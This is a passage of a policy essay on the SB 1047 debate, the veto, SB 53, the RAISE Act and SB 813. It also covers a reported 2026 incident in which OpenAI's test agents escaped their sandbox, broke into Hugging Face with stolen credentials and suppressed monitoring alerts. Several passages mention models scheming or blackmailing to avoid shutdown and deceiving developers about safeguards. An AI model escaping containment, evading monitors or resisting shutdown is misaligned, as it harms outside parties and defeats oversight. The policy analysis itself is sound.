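The open letters do not show which side most scientists took. The sponsors counted over 70 academic researchers on their side, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill had 228 signatures. Berkeley professors were listed first, but many of the other signers were startup founders, executives and engineers. Researchers at Caltech and across the University of California also wrote against the bill. People sign such letters because they already care about the outcome and because someone asks them to, so the totals mostly show which side organized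 better.

Citation counts are good evidence that Hinton and Bengio understand neural networks, and LeCun's record is good evidence that he does too. But citation counts are much weaker evidence of whether a California jury would punish Meta for publishing a model, the central question in the argument over open source.

### The September post, and who it was about

Direct exchanges among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun over the bill are hard to find. Hinton and Bengio signed a letter together. Bengio addressed his article to Li, and LeCun's posts praised Ng and Li and mocked Hendrycks. The reporter Hetzner contrasted LeCun with Hinton but quoted neither man on the other.

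LeCun's post of 11 September is the apparent exception. VentureBeat presented it as "LeCun vs. Hinton" and as a direct response to Hinton's endorsement of the AI company employees' letter. LeCun said the supporters' view was distorted by "inexperience", by naivety about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and by "wild overestimates of their employer's lead and their ability to make fast progress".

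Very little of LeCun's description fits Hinton. He was 76, had worked on neural networks for decades, and had left Google more than a year earlier, so he had no employer whose lead he could overestimate. The description fits the employees very well. Many of them worked at companies racing to build the most powerful models, and they had just told Newsom that those models might soon pose severe risks. LeCun may have meant to include Hinton among the people they had misled, but he doesn't name him in the quoted passage.

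People inside a company see unreleased models and test results that outsiders do not, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also spend their days among colleagues who believe in the company's plans. LeCun's post argued that the influence of those colleagues outweighed the benefit of inside knowledge. He offered no evidence for this in the words VentureBeat quoted, and the employees had not published the internal results they would have needed to answer him.

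### Charges of self-interest

LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill and made the same argument about open source as he did in its letter to legislators. Understanding AI quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that earlier releases of its server and data center designs had saved the company billions. Meta therefore had money at stake in the freedom to publish, although LeCun wrote that the company would be fine. But he had not signed the extinction statement of May 2023, months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so his doubts about the danger predated the bill.

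Li's critics pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her startup. Lovely complained, rightly, that *Fortune* had not disclosed this to her readers. The firm championed small companies against large ones, but it had also invested in OpenAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Still, a Stanford professor could share Li's worry about universities losing access to open models without any investor's influence.

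The supporters had interests too. Goldman reported that the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work to reduce risks from advanced AI. Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's xAI, which would probably have had to obey the law if it kept building larger models, and Musk endorsed the bill in August. Opponents also suspected the center of seeking influence over the Board of Frontier Models, a suspicion Wiener called "a conspiracy theory". The final bill gave the governor five of the board's nine appointments and legislative leaders the other four. It reserved one seat for an AI safety expert, one for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, so the center could not have controlled the board without a lot of help from the politicians making the appointments.

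Some of the employees who signed the September letter still worked for companies that opposed the bill. They were asking the governor to regulate their own employers, which is hard to explain if the whole dispute was about money.

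## The veto, the laws that followed and how the forecasts fared

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a day before his deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) named none of the three researchers and did not indicate whose advice he had followed. Earlier that month he had said in an interview, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". His reasons match LeCun's side on some points and Hinton and Bengio's on others, so they don't show who persuaded him.

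### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. But nobody can measure a model's risks before it exists, and SB 1047 used size to decide which developers had to test for those risks.

He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. The objection was partly fair, since the bill's fixed $100 million floor would have exempted a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But it is an argument for a broader law, which would have covered the startups and universities that LeCun, Ng and Li wanted to protect.

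Newsom came closest to LeCun's side when he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Ng had similarly argued for regulating applications. This approach suits hiring software or medical tools but not weapons, because someone at home could ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent without using anyone's sensitive data.

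Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about what they can do and how fast that is changing. The lack of such evidence was a fair criticism of Hinton and Bengio's letter, which relied heavily on its signers' standing, but LeCun's posts had offered no measurements either. SB 1047 itself would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted by requiring developers to keep records detailed enough to repeat their tests and to publish yearly audit reports.

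Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in national security risks, a view close to OpenAI's. He worried about curtailing innovation, but his reasons for the veto were mostly different from LeCun's, and he did not mention open-source models, the subject of LeCun's main argument against the bill.

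### The override that never came, and Li's expert group

Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity". The legislature could have overridden it with a two-thirds vote in both houses but never did. The Los Angeles Times had said an override would be unusual. The Senate had passed the final bill with more than two-thirds of its members, but the Assembly would have needed 54 of its 80 members, six more than had voted for the bill in August.

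On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 896. According to the California Governor's Office (2024), it required the state's emergency agency to do more to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties. He also announced a group of experts to propose new safeguards. Its leaders were to be Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

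The final report of Li's group, published on 17 June 2025, gave the bill's supporters better evidence than their own letter had, although her appointment had seemed like a win for opponents. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the group's finding that, since its March draft, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of their models. The group also found "concerning capability jumps" in the AI companies' own reports. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify".

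### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Wiener used the group's recommendations to write SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue of about $500 million or more |
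| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Published with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or at once if there is imminent physical danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | A narrower group of employees |
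| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such duty |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No such ban |
| Liability | For harm caused by failing to take reasonable care | No new liability for harm; penalties for breaking the law's own rules |

SB 53 kept the part of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticized most. It still selects models by computing power, regardless of where companies use them. It doesn't cover small, specialized models, and SB 1047 wouldn't have either. Newsom could answer that a crude threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires companies to publish information. The California Governor's Office (2025) also noted that a state department will recommend updates to the law every year. Still, Newsom accepted in 2025 the kind of threshold he had objected to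 in 2024, so how much the law required of companies probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

The new law added a requirement that companies report certain cases in which a model deceives them about how well its safeguards are working, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's office called this a world first.

Critics thought Wiener had given up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability were traded away. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), found that late amendments had also narrowed which employees the law protects. Those lost protections matter more because SB 53 requires no outside audits.

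Hinton and Bengio both backed SB 53 in statements published on 9 July by Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Hinton called greater transparency "an important step towards addressing those risks". Bengio pointed to recent evidence that advanced models could resort to "deceptive behavior like blackmail and cheating" to avoid being shut down or to reach other goals. Both were commenting on an earlier version of the bill, which differed from the final text. For example, the July version would have had companies report incidents to the attorney general.

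In 2024 Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", and SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, the bill he was praising then. He and Bengio both supported SB 53 but called it only a step. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2024 letter with them, also welcomed SB 53, but repeated the complaint that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 813

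New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", similar to SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The agreed version uses SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It should take effect in January 2027.

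Outside assessment of AI models returned to California law in a voluntary form. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported the next day. The law sets up a system for the state to designate independent organizations that can assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the system as voluntary and gives 1 January as the law's effective date. A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime.

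Hinton and Bengio had backed SB 813 in a letter of 17 April 2025, published by Fathom (2025), a group promoting the idea behind the bill. Russell and Lessig also signed, so the letter had the support of all four people who wrote the SB 1047 letter. The version they supported offered companies "certain legal protections under state law" if they chose to take part. SB 1047, by contrast, would have made it easier for the state to sue careless developers.

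The letter suggests that Hinton and Bengio cared about more than holding companies liable, because they were willing to try offering legal protections to companies that let outsiders check their work. However, the signers acknowledged that they might disagree about other policies, and a person can support a modest bill after losing a stronger one. McNerney's summary of the signed law does not list any legal protections among its main provisions.

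### Did the mistake become evident within a year?

On 7 August 2024, Hinton, Bengio and their co-signers predicted that rejecting SB 1047 would look like a worse mistake within a year. By August 2025, the case for taking the risks seriously had become stronger. Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, had helped to strengthen it with her group's findings, which appeared ten months after the prediction. The signers could also point to tests in which models had schemed to avoid being shut down.

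It is harder to say whether the veto was a mistake, because that depends on what SB 1047 would have changed. The leading companies had already promised to test for safety, and some were publishing the results that worried Li's group. The professors were right about the direction of the evidence, but nothing in that first year showed that the bill's audits or liability rules would have prevented a particular harm.

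A better test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models. AI agents running on those models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

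The professors had warned in 2024 that autonomous agents would make attacks by AI more dangerous, and autonomous agents carried out this attack. But it was far smaller than the disasters described in their letter, and nobody has suggested that it caused close to $500 million in damage.

SB 53 did not cover the first rogue AI hacks. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considered this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

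### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

OpenAI's experimental models were very probably large enough for SB 1047 to cover them. The bill would still have allowed the test, because it let developers evaluate even a model too risky to release. Its security rules were also mainly meant to keep out thieves and other outsiders, whereas the danger in this test came from the model getting out.

The reporting rule fits the incident better. Under SB 1047, a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested was a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that last condition, but a mass break-in by hacking agents would probably have met it. OpenAI would then have had to report the incident to the attorney general. The company would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

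An auditor might have found problems at OpenAI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but that ability helps little if the company doesn't know its model has escaped.

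Newsom and Ng's preferred approach, regulating AI by where companies deploy it, would have done no better. It would not have covered this attack, because OpenAI had not deployed the models anywhere. The attack also did not come from one of the smaller, specialized models that Newsom worried about in his veto message.

### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights a community shares. Neither was written for AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

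He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

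Both sides of the 2024 argument can cite the suit. Opponents of SB 1047 can say it shows that California had laws it could use against a careless AI developer. Supporters can say that the state had to stretch general laws to cover the case, and that it had to investigate to learn of incidents that a stronger reporting law might have revealed.

The penalties are also very different. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of at least $10 million for a first violation on any model it covered. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum in Bonta's case. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

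### LeCun's forecast about the pace of progress

In September 2024 LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a distorted view of what AI would soon be able to do. He was wrong about hacking, at least. Less than two years later, hundreds of AI agents coordinated a break-in using a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI has since reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable.

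LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what OpenAI asked, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

His explanation is plausible and close to Bonta's. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But if better precautions by the developer would have prevented the attack, that is a reason to require them. SB 1047 required reasonable care on the assumption that companies could prevent disasters and sometimes wouldn't bother. LeCun can still argue that the bill was badly written or that existing law is enough, but his account of the break-in makes it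 harder to say that such laws rest on an illusion.

The attack is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction, which LeCun also said does not worry him "at all". A company can lose control of hacking agents for a few days even if humanity is nowhere near losing control to AI.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. The company is trying to build "world models", AI systems that learn how the world behaves rather than mainly learning from text. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he considers large language models a dead end.

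LeCun has kept his views since leaving Meta, so they were probably never just his employer's. He now has a different interest, since his company competes with the labs whose models he calls a dead end. He may be right in the long run that those models won't lead to human-like intelligence, but they can still be very good at breaking into computers.

### Would the bill have killed open models?

LeCun also forecast that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI" if it became law. It didn't become law, so events since 2024 can neither confirm nor refute his forecast. If open models have thrived, for example, he can credit the veto.

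Meta's decisions since the veto also can't show how its lawyers would have reacted to the threat of a suit for damages. If the company keeps the weights of its best models to itself, SB 1047 can't be the cause. We could conclude at most that a company can have other reasons to close its models, which would weaken the assumption that models would stay open as long as California didn't regulate them. If Meta keeps publishing the weights, we learn only that it does so when no such law exists.

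SB 53's first year is a slightly better guide, because it is an enacted law that applies to both open and closed models. If companies kept releasing open models under it, that would be evidence against the broader fear that any regulation of frontier models drives them away. But LeCun's side mainly feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and SB 53 creates no new liability for that. The RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases before it could take effect. To test LeCun's prediction, a state would have to pass a law much closer to SB 1047 and see whether companies still published their most powerful models.
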